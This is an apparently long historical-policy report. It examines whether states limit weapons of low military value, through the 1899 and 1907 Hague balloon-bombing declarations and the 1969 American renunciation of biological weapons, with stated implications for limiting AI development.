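# Arms-control agreements on weapons of low military value, and what they imply for limits on AI

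## The claim and how to test it

In arms control, states restrict their own and each other's weapons. The restriction can apply at any stage of a weapon's life. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep a technology from spreading. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid their members to make or hold the weapon, the American–Soviet strategic arms treaties capped numbers, and agreements between the world wars let navies keep submarines but tried to govern how they used them. Restraint means that a state does not build, test, hold or use a weapon it could have, and it does not require a treaty. A government can give up a weapon by its own declaration, and two rivals can hold back without writing anything down, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the neutron bomb. Restraint of any kind is uncommon. The defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth survey attempts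 from ancient bans on poison onwards in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They note that states mostly compete in military technology with no mutual limits, and that the rivalries that most need limits are those with the least trust.

One old explanation of the exceptions is that governments limit a weapon more readily when it adds little to what they already have. In a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, M. W. Royse noted that delegates to the Hague peace conferences had kept the high-explosive shell, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes, but had condemned expanding bullets and free balloons, which he thought inefficient or useless. He concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

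If Royse was right, states easily agree to limit a weapon that none of them wants much, but the limit is at risk once one of them does. We can test this claim on five cases: bombing from balloons, biological weapons, nuclear tests, missile defence and anti-personnel mines. The result also matters for proposals to limit AI development. But we first need a more precise definition of "adds little", because writers use it for several different conditions.

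### What low value means

The marginal military value of a weapon is how much the weapon, or more of it, adds to a state's security given what the state already has. This value depends on the state and the time, so it differs from destructive power. A germ weapon that could kill a city's population may add almost nothing to the security of a state that can already destroy the city with nuclear missiles, but a great deal to the security of a state that cannot.

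A weapon's military value can be low because the weapon works badly. A free balloon drifts with the wind, so an army that drops explosives from one has little control over where they land.

A weapon's military value can also be low because another weapon or method does most of the same job. For example, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers that permanently blind enemy soldiers but allows "dazzlers," which also disable soldiers by blinding them temporarily. In a study of which weapon bans succeed, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) argues that states are generally more willing to give up a weapon when they can reach the same military objective by other means.

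A weapon that works and has no replacement can also have low military value if the opponent has a countermeasure, a cheaper step that cancels much of its effect. Poison gas was terrifying against troops without masks, but the military lawyer Sean Watts writes in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) that it could do little more than harass prepared defenders or briefly delay their operations. Missile defence is another example. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), an exchange among historians and political scientists, recalls that the United States gave up defences "deemed cost-ineffective at the margins", meaning that an attacker could add missiles for less than the defender would pay to stop them.

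These conditions end in different ways, which affects how long an agreement lasts. Engineers can improve a bad weapon. A substitute protects an agreement only among states that have one, and only while they keep it. A countermeasure lasts until somebody finds a way round it or the opponent can no longer afford it.

Low military value can also mean either that a weapon's value has declined or that it has not yet risen. When states banned the use of gas in 1925, they had evidence from a war which, in Watts's account, had shown that gas made no war-winning contribution. Nobody had fielded a blinding laser when the 1995 protocol banned it, so the judgement there was a forecast. Such forecasts can go badly wrong. Crootof observes that states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons and far less willing once the aeroplane existed.

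States may or may not find it easier to limit a weapon whose value is still to come. Watts finds that weapons which armies have not yet deployed have been "somewhat tolerant" of regulation, though he calls the connection tenuous. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint could be easier because the armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon and no office inside the ministry exists to defend it. They also suggest that it could be harder, because a state may not want to sign away something whose worth it cannot yet estimate. In a later paper, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts judged a meaningful treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves unlikely in the near term, and gave uncertainty about their effectiveness as a leading reason. States may therefore be less willing to give up a weapon of unknown use than one they know to be useless, even if neither adds to their security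 today.

### How much weight effectiveness carries

Watts reviewed the history of weapons law, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms, and identified six traits that affect whether attempts to regulate a weapon succeed: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military medicine can treat the wounds it causes, how much it disrupts the existing military and social order, and its public notoriety. He writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important. He distinguishes between giving access to enemies whom other weapons cannot reach and winning battles and wars outright.

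Watts uses incendiary weapons as his example of access. Burning fuel gets into trenches and bunkers that resist almost everything else, and despite long campaigns against the suffering it causes, states have agreed only to limit its use near concentrations of civilians. His example of dominance is nuclear weapons, which no specific rule in the law of war covers. He puts chemical and biological weapons at the other end, and suspects that states banned them at least as much because they performed poorly as because they were horrifying.

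Crootof asked a narrower question, about outright bans and not regulation in general, and found eight traits that seem to favour success:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- other means exist to do its job;
- the prohibition is clear and narrow;
- earlier rules already cover the weapon or a similar one;
- the public and campaigning organisations care;
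- enough states, and the right ones, commit themselves.

Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. That is a fair reading of Watts, though he says only "may be". It is more of an interpretation of Crootof, who says expressly that she does not weigh the traits against each other and calls state commitment the best indicator of success. Her article gives this reading some support, since she finds that in most failed bans the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do what it did. When she later merged her list with Watts's for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, ineffectiveness came first and the existence of other means second, but the order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking. Her best indicator, state commitment, is itself close to what needs explaining, because a state's willingness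 to commit presumably depends in part on what it gives up.

Scharre and Lamberth built on these two studies with their own framework, which sorts the influences on arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, its indiscriminate effects, and the danger it poses to stability or to the political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can draw a clear line, keep to it in practice, and see whether others are keeping to it, and on how many states have to agree. Military value is the most important factor in desirability. Scharre and Lamberth note that most successful bans concern weapons that are not very effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states cannot ban a weapon with military value.

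Scharre and Lamberth's main example is poison gas. Even the threat of gas slows an enemy down, because soldiers in masks see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot badly. An army that thought only of effectiveness would use gas often, but most armies do not. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the suffering gas causes and to fear of retaliation in kind. They note that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with it. Crootof also counts chemical weapons as an exception to the rule.

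Watts uses this same weapon to illustrate the rule. He asks whether gas could win a war, while the others ask whether it helps on a battlefield, so they reach opposite conclusions from much the same history. The German example does not settle the matter either. Victims who could not retaliate with gas usually also lacked masks, which made gas most effective against them, so fear of reprisal and the presence of a countermeasure predict the same pattern of use.

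The disagreement exposes a weakness in the claim. If historians can decide afterward how useful a weapon was, they can call any weapon whose ban held useless, and no case could count against the claim. The only way to prevent this is to judge a weapon's usefulness by what governments believed at the time, and why they believed it.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray took a more radical position. The jacket of his *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) describes what he called the Arms Control Paradox: the stronger the motives nations have to fight one another, the less interest they have in limiting arms. Sibylle Bauer summarizes the paradox as the view that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Gray quipped about the record since the 1920s, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", a line from the book that Keith Payne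 quotes in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026).

Gray's paradox is easily confused with Royse's rule, but the two explain the obstacle to agreement differently. Royse attributes it to the weapon's usefulness, while Gray attributes it to the hostility between the states and treats the weapon as a symptom. Their predictions differ when two bitter rivals consider limiting a weapon that neither much wants. Royse would expect them to agree, whereas Gray would expect them to agree on little, and on nothing important.

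The view has current defenders. Dodge, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the United States keeps its treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames an American habit of assuming that opponents share American goals. Both are policy advocates, but their claim is specific enough to test against the historical record. If they are right, restraint should fail as soon as the forbidden weapon is worth having, and adversaries should be the first to abandon it.

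The Cold War arms treaties are evidence against Gray, because Washington and Moscow concluded them when they were about as hostile as two states at peace can be. Scharre and Lamberth count several of these treaties as successes, at least for a time. A follower of Gray can reply that they limited only what the two sides were content to leave alone. That may be true of some of them, but the reply makes the value of the particular weapon decisive, which is Royse's position. It also carries the same risk of circularity, since any treaty that worked becomes, by definition, one that nobody needed. Bauer thinks that arms control remains useful despite a mixed record, partly because its role has widened to include transparency and the exchange of information.

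### A condition for accepting a ban

It helps to write down what a government gives and gets. The condition that follows is this report's own, and none of the scholars above proposes it. A state accepts a ban if

s + c + p > v + k

where s is the gain from its rivals' restraint, c the money saved, p the political gain at home and abroad, v the marginal value of the weapon it gives up, and k the loss it expects if others cheat.

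Most of these terms appear in the literature under other names. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of Cold War arms control theory, held that arms control was meant to make war less likely, less violent if it came, and less expensive to prepare for. The first two aims belong in s and the last mostly in c. Jon Wolfsthal (2020) describes the United States as accepting limits on forces that could be useful to it (v), and a risk that the partner will not keep its word (k), when it must do so to get the partner's commitment (s). Horror at a weapon adds to s, because a state does not want the weapon used against it, and to p, because the public rewards a government that renounces it.

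The numbers below are invented, and only their relations matter.

| Situation | s | c | p | v | k | Gain (s + c + p) | Cost (v + k) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is valuable to both sides | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 11 | Refuses |
| Its value falls for this state only | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Accepts |
| Its value falls for the rival too | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Refuses |
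| The same, with a larger political gain | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Accepts |
| The value returns on both sides | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 11 | Would rather leave |

The first two rows illustrate Royse's rule. When v drops from 10 to 3 and nothing else changes, a ban goes from unacceptable to attractive.

Usually, though, the weapon has become less useful to the rival as well, so the state gains less from the rival's giving it up. With s down to 1, the ban fails again, because the state would give up little by signing but also gain little. At p = 2 the two sides of the condition are equal, and the state signs only when p reaches 3. So low value alone does not produce an agreement between similar states. Another motive is needed, and where a banned weapon was of little use to anybody, we should expect to find a government that wanted the credit, faced a campaign, or needed something to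 show for a conference.

The second row describes a state whose own need for the weapon has fallen while its rival's weapon is still dangerous, perhaps because the state has a substitute and the rival has none. That state will strongly favor the ban, but a treaty needs both signatures. The rival would give up something worth 10 in return for the restraint of an opponent who hardly needed the weapon, so its s might be 1, and with c, p and k at 1 each it would weigh a gain of 3 against a cost of 11. A proposal that looks generous to one side can look like a trap to the other, and sometimes it is meant to be one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims that states pursue through negotiation (disarmament, stability between rivals, and advantage over them) and finds that successful agreements have often served several at once.

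The durability of any such agreement depends on the case in the last row. Suppose the state signed in the fourth situation, with p at 3, and technology then restores the weapon's value to both sides. The gain is now 8 and the cost 11, so the state stays only if its exit cost, meaning what it would lose politically, legally or materially by leaving, exceeds 3. The exit cost would probably have to be higher than that, because k is likely to rise as the weapon improves. Cheating does little harm when the weapon is useless but might lose the other side a war when it is decisive. If k rose from 1 to 3, the exit cost would have to exceed 5.

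A ban can also become harder to leave after some years in force, because it can add to the stigma against the weapon. Crootof reports that many observers credit the landmine treaty with much of the stigma now attached to mines. We cannot calculate whether this disincentive to leave will grow faster than the weapon's value.

The condition is useful for showing where to look, but no one can measure these quantities in practice. It also treats a government as a single decision-maker, although a general, a finance minister and a weapons laboratory may each hold a different view of v.

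### Three questions for each case

The credibility of a judgment that a weapon had low military value depends on who made it and on what evidence. A judgment made after trials or a war by the officers who would have used the weapon deserves more trust than one made by a diplomat defending a treaty already signed. It also matters whether the person judging was describing a weapon that had failed or predicting that one would.

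A judgement that a weapon has little military value can coincide with an agreement to limit it without causing that agreement. The agreement can also be the reason the weapon has little value. Crootof points out that states are less likely to spend research money on weapons related to a clearly forbidden one, so a weapon may be poor today because a treaty stopped its development years ago. Good evidence that the judgement caused the agreement would be a low assessment made before the decision, papers in which officials gave it as a reason, and a refusal by the same government, at about the same time, to limit something it valued more. Royse's list of what the Hague delegates kept and what they gave up provides rough evidence of the third kind. Officials' papers are easier to find in Washington than in Moscow, so the Soviet reasoning behind an agreement often has to remain a guess.

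One test is whether restraint held when the weapon's military value rose. Years of compliance with a ban on a weapon that nobody wants are weak evidence that the ban restrains anyone. Better evidence comes when a new technology, a new enemy or the loss of a substitute makes the weapon attractive again, and a state has to decide whether to give up a military advantage to keep its word. In some cases this happened within a decade or so, and in others it is happening only now.

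## The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons

In 1899 the Russian emperor invited governments to The Hague for what the public took to be a disarmament conference. Russia proposed to freeze military forces and budgets for a few years, restrict explosives and new firearms, and ban submarine torpedo boats and the dropping of projectiles from balloons. The great powers refused to limit the weapons their forces depended on, but they accepted the balloon ban, and the full conference passed it without debate. M. W. Royse describes these events in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), which is also the source of his rule about effectiveness.

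### Why delegates thought balloons useless

A free balloon drifted with the wind and could not return to its own lines. Armies had used tethered balloons for observation since the 1790s, but they had seldom tried to bomb from the air, and their attempts had gone badly. Colonel Ted Richard, an American military lawyer, recounts two attempts in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). In 1812 Russia built a large shark-shaped balloon to drop explosives on Napoleon's army, but it missed the battle of Borodino, collapsed on leaving its hangar, and in its final version rose only 12 or 13 metres. In 1849 Austrian troops besieging Venice released paper balloons carrying bombs, and the wind blew some of them back over the Austrian lines. Royse found no record of anyone even experimenting with balloon bombing in the half-century before the conference,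 apart from some failed trials in 1854.

Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, wrote in his official report that balloons were so inaccurate that the people they hit might be "entirely disconnected from any conflict which may be in process". Hurting them, he argued, would bring the attacker no practical advantage. His argument was both humanitarian and military, because the inaccuracy that endangered bystanders also made the weapon worthless.

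Crozier was franker in the conference's sub-commission on weapons, where he told the other delegates that when they had declined to restrict a weapon, they had meant to protect its "efficacy", even at the risk of more suffering. He said they had restricted only methods that were needlessly cruel and not needed for efficiency. This is unusually good evidence that low value helped cause the agreement, because an officer made the judgement before the decision and gave it as a reason, and the same governments refused to limit weapons they valued more. For example, they declined to ban submarine torpedo boats because the smaller naval states saw them as a cheap defence against large fleets.

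Royse went too far in concluding that the motives behind the declaration were "entirely without humanitarian sentiment". The Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, supported the ban because he expected air attack to become terrible. He warned that balloons might one day drop poisonous or sleep-inducing gases on troops. But the conference limited the ban to five years, a limit that delegates with such fears had no reason to want.

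### The five-year term

Russia had asked for a permanent ban, and a majority of the sub-commission voted for one. Crozier objected that the delegates had no experience with the weapons they proposed to ban forever, and suggested a five-year ban instead. France, Britain and Romania voted against the permanent ban and said they preferred Crozier's proposal. When Crozier raised the amendment again in the full commission, only the Russian delegate objected. He asked for at least ten years, but accepted five to make the vote unanimous.

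Historians disagree about Crozier's role. Richard notes that A. Pearce Higgins's commentary on the Hague conferences credits Crozier with a "strenuous attempt" to make the declaration permanent, while Royse calls the American delegation perhaps the most active opponent of permanence. The speeches and votes that Royse cites from the conference proceedings support his version, and Higgins is probably wrong unless Crozier changed sides during the conference.

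The officers who wanted a short term had seen or heard of aircraft that could steer. The French airship *La France* had flown in 1884, the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont was flying small motor-driven airships over Paris, and Count Zeppelin had begun building a far larger one. In the United States, the government had allotted Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a man, and Royse thinks this work probably influenced Crozier. A five-year ban let these projects continue while governments waited to see what they produced. General Mounier of France said that better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war", and that the prohibition should therefore have a limit.

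Royse suspects that Russia wanted permanence for the opposite reason. Russia had ordered a French airship and rejected it as deficient, and another, built in St Petersburg, had met with disaster while its crew was inflating it. Under a permanent ban, Russia would have given up little, and the ban would have held back countries that were succeeding where it had failed. No Russian official admitted to this motive, so it is an inference from the timing.

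*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, bars its parties from launching projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban applied only in a war between parties, and it lapsed for everyone in that war as soon as a state outside the declaration joined either side. A party could also leave on one year's notice. These terms reduced what a state could lose by keeping a promise that its enemies had not made.

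Royse says the ban expired in 1904, apparently counting from the signing. The Netherlands, which keeps the treaty, counts from the first ratifications. Its treaty database, Verdragenbank, gives 4 September 1905 as the expiry date for every party, including France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan, in *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

The only possible test of the declaration during those five years was the war of 1904–1905 between Russia and Japan. The declaration bound both countries, and neither bombed from the air. Royse gives it no credit for this, because both sides had only balloons that could not be steered, and any balloon sent over enemy lines would almost certainly have been captured.

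### The refusal to renew in 1907

By the time governments met again at The Hague in June 1907, airships could steer and carry a load. A French airship had covered 60-mile stretches at nearly 25 miles an hour in 1902 and 1903, and its successor took part in bombing trials. France had two airships in military service in 1907 and was building more. Count Zeppelin's third airship flew for more than eight hours that year. Aeroplanes in Europe could make only short hops, with a record of a quarter of a mile in October 1907, and had no practical military use yet.

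Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *The Peace Convention*, a press cable of August 1907 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that thirty states voted in favour in committee, five voted against, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany agreed only on condition that everyone did, which the legal scholar Christian Meurer regarded as a polite refusal. In the end 27 of the 44 states signed, including 24 of the 35 smaller ones. Among the larger powers, only Britain, the United States and Austria-Hungary signed, while France, Germany, Russia, Italy, Japan and Spain did not.

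Royse explains the split by differences in air strength. France and Germany had the only substantial airship fleets and would have given up the most under a ban. The United States had no airships. Britain had one experimental airship and a navy that could not stop aircraft from crossing the Channel, so it wanted the ban. Its delegate, Lord Reay, argued that fighting on land and sea was enough and that it would be better to leave the air free.

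The pattern is clearest for these four countries. Japan was a weak air power and still refused, as did Sweden, Denmark and Paraguay. For some of the weaker states, the reciprocity clause may explain their decisions better than their own air strength does. Once France and Germany were outside the agreement, any war that included either of them would release the signatories from the ban, so a European state gained little by signing and Britain risked little.

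Italy's proposal at the conference closely fits Royse's rule. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, recounts that Italy suggested banning bombardment from balloons that could not be steered and had no military crew, and subjecting military airships to the ordinary rules of bombardment. The ban would then have covered only the militarily useless balloons. The conference instead adopted a French solution, adding the words "by whatever means" to Article 25 of the rules on land warfare, which already forbade attacks on undefended towns. The air powers could accept this because it restricted which targets they could attack but let them keep the weapon.

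Between 1899 and 1907 the political gain from a ban fell while the weapon's value rose, and either change would have made renewal harder. The 1907 result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of military value than it appears. In 1899 the public expected disarmament, and a ban on balloons gave delegates something to show for the conference. By 1907 Russia had taken arms limitation off the programme, and expectations were low. But the weaker political incentive applied to all the great powers, so it does not explain why the two with airship fleets refused to sign while Britain and the United States signed.

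The balloon ban therefore covered a weapon that was not yet useful, rather than one that had stopped being useful. Bombing from the air had little value in 1899 because nobody had made it work, and the officers who limited the ban to five years expected that this might change. The expiry date made it easier for France and Britain to agree, and later let France, Germany and Russia drop the ban without breaking a promise or announcing a withdrawal. If the ban had been permanent, a state that wanted to bomb from the air would have had to give notice and accept the blame. Because it lasted only five years, its supporters had to collect every signature again. This difference would matter just as much in an agreement on AI.

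### Whether a permanent ban would have held

In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, an Italian airman dropped small bombs by hand from an aeroplane, the first such attack on record. The following March, a newspaper reported that an Italian airship had bombed a town near Tripoli and killed four civilians. The article in the *American Journal of International Law* could not confirm the report, but found that neither side was bound by the 1907 declaration, because Turkey had signed it but Italy had not.

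In the First World War, Germany bombed Liège from a Zeppelin within about a month of the outbreak, killing nine civilians, and later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. Scharre and Lamberth describe Germany as acting "despite" the Hague prohibitions, but neither balloon declaration bound Germany, because the first had expired and Germany had never signed the second. The rule on undefended towns was separate from these declarations.

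A permanent ban might not have prevented any of this. If the 1899 text had stayed in force with its reciprocity clause unchanged, it would not have covered the Libyan war, because the Dutch record shows no Turkish ratification. It would have lapsed within days in 1914, when Britain, a non-party, entered the war on 4 August. Britain might have joined a permanent declaration later, but it had voted against permanence in 1899. France or Germany could also have given a year's notice of withdrawal at any time after 1905.

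There is also evidence that states would have broken a stronger promise. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians, and Germany immediately bombed Polish cities. Britain and Germany showed more restraint towards each other until August 1940, when German aircraft lost their way and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and within weeks both sides had abandoned restraint. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse partly to the rule itself, which was harder to follow than a ban on gas because inaccurate bombs could hit civilians by mistake, whereas nobody could use gas by mistake.

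The great powers would probably have withdrawn from a permanent ban on all bombing from the air rather than kept it, because by the 1930s they were all building their forces around aircraft. Gas, by contrast, promised little advantage against prepared troops who could reply in kind. The best argument that the expiry date did harm is that a permanent ban would have drawn a simple line, as the ban on gas did.

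The United States, which had ratified the 1907 declaration, came close to doing so. France, Russia and the Axis powers were not parties, so the declaration did not bind American forces in the Second World War. The United States generally followed such treaties even against enemies outside them, but by May 1942 it had bombers worth using, and the War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

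The free balloon remained as poor a weapon as Crozier had thought. Britain released balloons trailing wires to short-circuit German power lines, and many carried incendiaries. One attack cut power in Leipzig and did more than $4 million in damage, but other balloons drifted to neutral countries, and one caused a train collision in Sweden. Japan launched about 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons towards North America from November 1944. Most never arrived, and only one killed anyone, a woman and five children in Oregon. But the ban's phrase "other new methods of a similar nature" also covered aircraft, which became far more valuable, and the great powers would not give up bombing from aircraft to keep a ban on balloons.

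### Armed balloons in Ukraine

The 1907 declaration has never expired. The British government's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) states that the ban lasts until the close of the Third Peace Conference, which never met. The declaration tied the ban's end to an event instead of a date, so a temporary agreement became indefinite by accident.

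For a century this had no practical effect. In 2025, according to reports cited in Richard's Lieber Institute article, Ukraine sent armed balloons against Russian oil refineries and targets in Moscow and Ryazan, and in December some carried attack drones as far as Moscow. The balloons still cannot steer, but recovered ones appear to have satellite positioning and remote controls, which would in theory let an operator choose when to release the weapon. They are cheap, fly very high, travel hundreds of miles or more and are hard to detect. Richard says only that they "may be" militarily effective, and Russian media call them weapons of terror.

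Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party, so the declaration does not apply to their war. The United States and China are parties and have not formally withdrawn. The American military's law manual lists the declaration among documents of mainly historical value, but Richard points out that disuse alone does not end a treaty. In April 2026, writing in a personal capacity, he urged the United States to give formal notice of withdrawal.

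Richard's argument is a small example of how an old restraint comes under pressure when the weapon it bans becomes useful again. The United States would lose almost nothing politically by leaving a treaty that few people remember. Richard still prefers formally withdrawing to ignoring it, because China could keep its position on the declaration vague and accuse the United States of a breach if American forces used such balloons in a war between them.

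## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1970

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. This was a renunciation rather than an agreement, because he did not wait for any other state to do the same. Unlike the weapon that the Hague delegates banned in 1899, which nobody had yet made to work, the one Nixon gave up had performed well in trials, and American scientists had spent 25 years developing it.

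### The arsenal and its doctrine

Biological weapons spread living organisms that cause disease. In 1969 the United States held lethal agents such as anthrax, incapacitating agents meant to make people temporarily ill, and anti-crop agents such as wheat rust. The Army developed them at Fort Detrick in Maryland and could produce them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. All of them decayed in storage. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, reported in October 1969 that maintaining the wheat rust stock alone took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

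The government had promised not to use lethal germs first, but it had kept the option of using incapacitating and anti-crop agents first. The armed forces needed the president's permission to use lethal germs at all. The staff concluded that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on either chemical or biological warfare.

The weapons could probably have killed on a very large scale. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that field trials had shown they could cause mass casualties, and that Nixon ended the programme just as it reached fruition. Wampler (2001) describes some of the tests in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a collection of declassified papers. Researchers in Utah blew Q fever over vaccinated volunteers, and others released harmless substitutes in the New York subway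 and at Washington's National Airport. In 1964 General J. H. Rothschild, the retired head of the programme, said that brucellosis bacteria sprayed over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

### The policy review

On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for an immediate review of the chemical and biological weapons programmes because he expected criticism of them to grow. On 28 May Kissinger issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), directing the departments to report on the threat from such weapons, on their usefulness, and on how American forces would test, store and use them. He also asked them to consider whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war. Nixon later said that there had been no such review for more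 than 15 years.

The Pentagon's contribution ran late, and Kissinger had to move the deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official guide to the documents. Laird had told his staff to include the views of every interested part of the department, and those views conflicted. His office concluded that the country needed only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons. Somebody wrote by hand on the National Security Council staff's typed summary that all agencies agreed with Laird's office "except JCS".

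While the review ran, the Pentagon stopped replacing decayed stocks, which would have shrunk the arsenal over time even without a decision.

The President's Science Advisory Committee had meanwhile finished its own study. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing agents and make no new ones. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed these recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He urged the White House to publicize any such decision widely, because years of inconsistent policy had left what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

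DuBridge and the council's staff made similar objections to the weapons. Diseases take time to develop, and DuBridge estimated perhaps two weeks of incubation followed by two weeks to retaliate. Nobody could predict with confidence how far an agent would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. The staff added that an attack might be impossible to trace, which would leave nobody to deter or punish.

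The most influential critic outside the government was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger. Wampler reports that Meselson gave Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were highly risky and had limited use. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) adds that the two men first discussed the subject after a chance meeting at an airport, and that Meselson had earlier encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing such weapons. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, and it wrongly claims that he stopped all the research, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate Meselson's role.

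The review gave Nixon four options for biological weapons:

1. keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons;
2. keep only incapacitating weapons;
3. keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defence;
4. continue research only for defence and to guard against technological surprise.

On 30 October a senior committee under Kissinger sent the draft back for revision. It decided, among other things, to treat biological and chemical warfare as separate subjects and to explain more clearly how offensive research differed from defensive research (Nixon Library, 2019). The final report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), opened with a warning that policymakers must keep the two kinds of weapon distinct. This separation made it possible to renounce biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

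On 17 November Kissinger recommended the fourth option to Nixon. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

### The National Security Council meeting

Nixon opened the council's meeting on 18 November by calling chemical and biological warfare "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes, which record a short and rather one-sided discussion.

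General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the programme as cheap deterrence. He said that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and that four-fifths of the programme was research, development and testing. The Pine Bluff plant could start production within 30 days, but would need two or three years to reopen if the government closed it. American intelligence could not establish what the Soviet Union had. Wheeler thought it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to a biological attack, and he asked to keep both the stockpile and the option of producing more.

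Part of Wheeler's own statement undercut this case. He said that if an enemy used biological weapons, the United States must answer with a massive conventional or nuclear attack. American germ weapons would then contribute little to the response, and it is hard to see how they would contribute much to deterrence. He also told the council that the stockpiles amounted to pounds, not tons, a figure that cannot have included the wheat rust.

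DuBridge replied that the value of a biological weapon for retaliation was unclear, because of the delay and the uncertainty about epidemics.

Wheeler then conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they wanted a minimal programme directed at defence. Laird, who spoke later, said more bluntly that biological warfare "does not have a deterrent quality". He wanted the United States to renounce it and continue immunisation and research. Two months later Kissinger recalled that the council had decided "with JCS endorsement" that biological weapons would make poor strategic weapons and that nuclear weapons were preferable.

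The minutes do not record why Wheeler changed his position. DuBridge's argument may have persuaded him. He may also have known that every other agency opposed him on biological weapons, and have cared more about keeping chemical ones. He conceded in a single meeting, which suggests that the Joint Chiefs had never valued the programme highly.

### What Nixon announced

In his public statement a week later, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He said the United States would renounce them in every form, even for retaliation. He also announced American support for the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

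Kissinger set out the details in National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), issued the same day. Biological research could continue for immunisation and safety, and could cover the offensive aspects scientists needed to understand to plan a defence. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter or answer a chemical attack. It renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, but exempted tear gas and herbicides, both of which its forces were using in Vietnam. The memorandum Wampler publishes contradicts his introduction, which describes the decision as ending offensive chemical programmes too.

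The first point of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ended the government's use of the term "chemical and biological warfare". Officials were to speak instead of "the Chemical Warfare Program" and "the Biological Research Program".

### In what sense the weapons had low value

Nixon's public reasons concerned how dangerous the weapons were, but in private his officials mostly discussed how little the weapons would add to American power. The two judgements are compatible, and the National Security Council staff made both in the same paper. They wrote that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles and that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

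The United States renounced biological weapons mainly because nuclear weapons were a substitute. Lethal germs were meant to kill populations, and in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably have done that already. Nuclear weapons also worked immediately and in a known place, whereas a disease would take weeks to show its effect.

Incapacitating agents had a different weakness. Making soldiers ill for some days could help a surprise landing, but it would achieve little after an enemy had attacked first. The staff could find an advantage only in a first strike against a poor, unprepared country that could not escalate, and such an attack would be very damaging politically. The agents could also kill. Kissinger told the council that the American incapacitant was "lethal to anyone without two nurses".

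Countermeasures mattered less, but they supported the same conclusion. The staff thought germs were easier to defend against than chemicals, because troops facing a chemical attack needed cumbersome protective clothing as well as masks.

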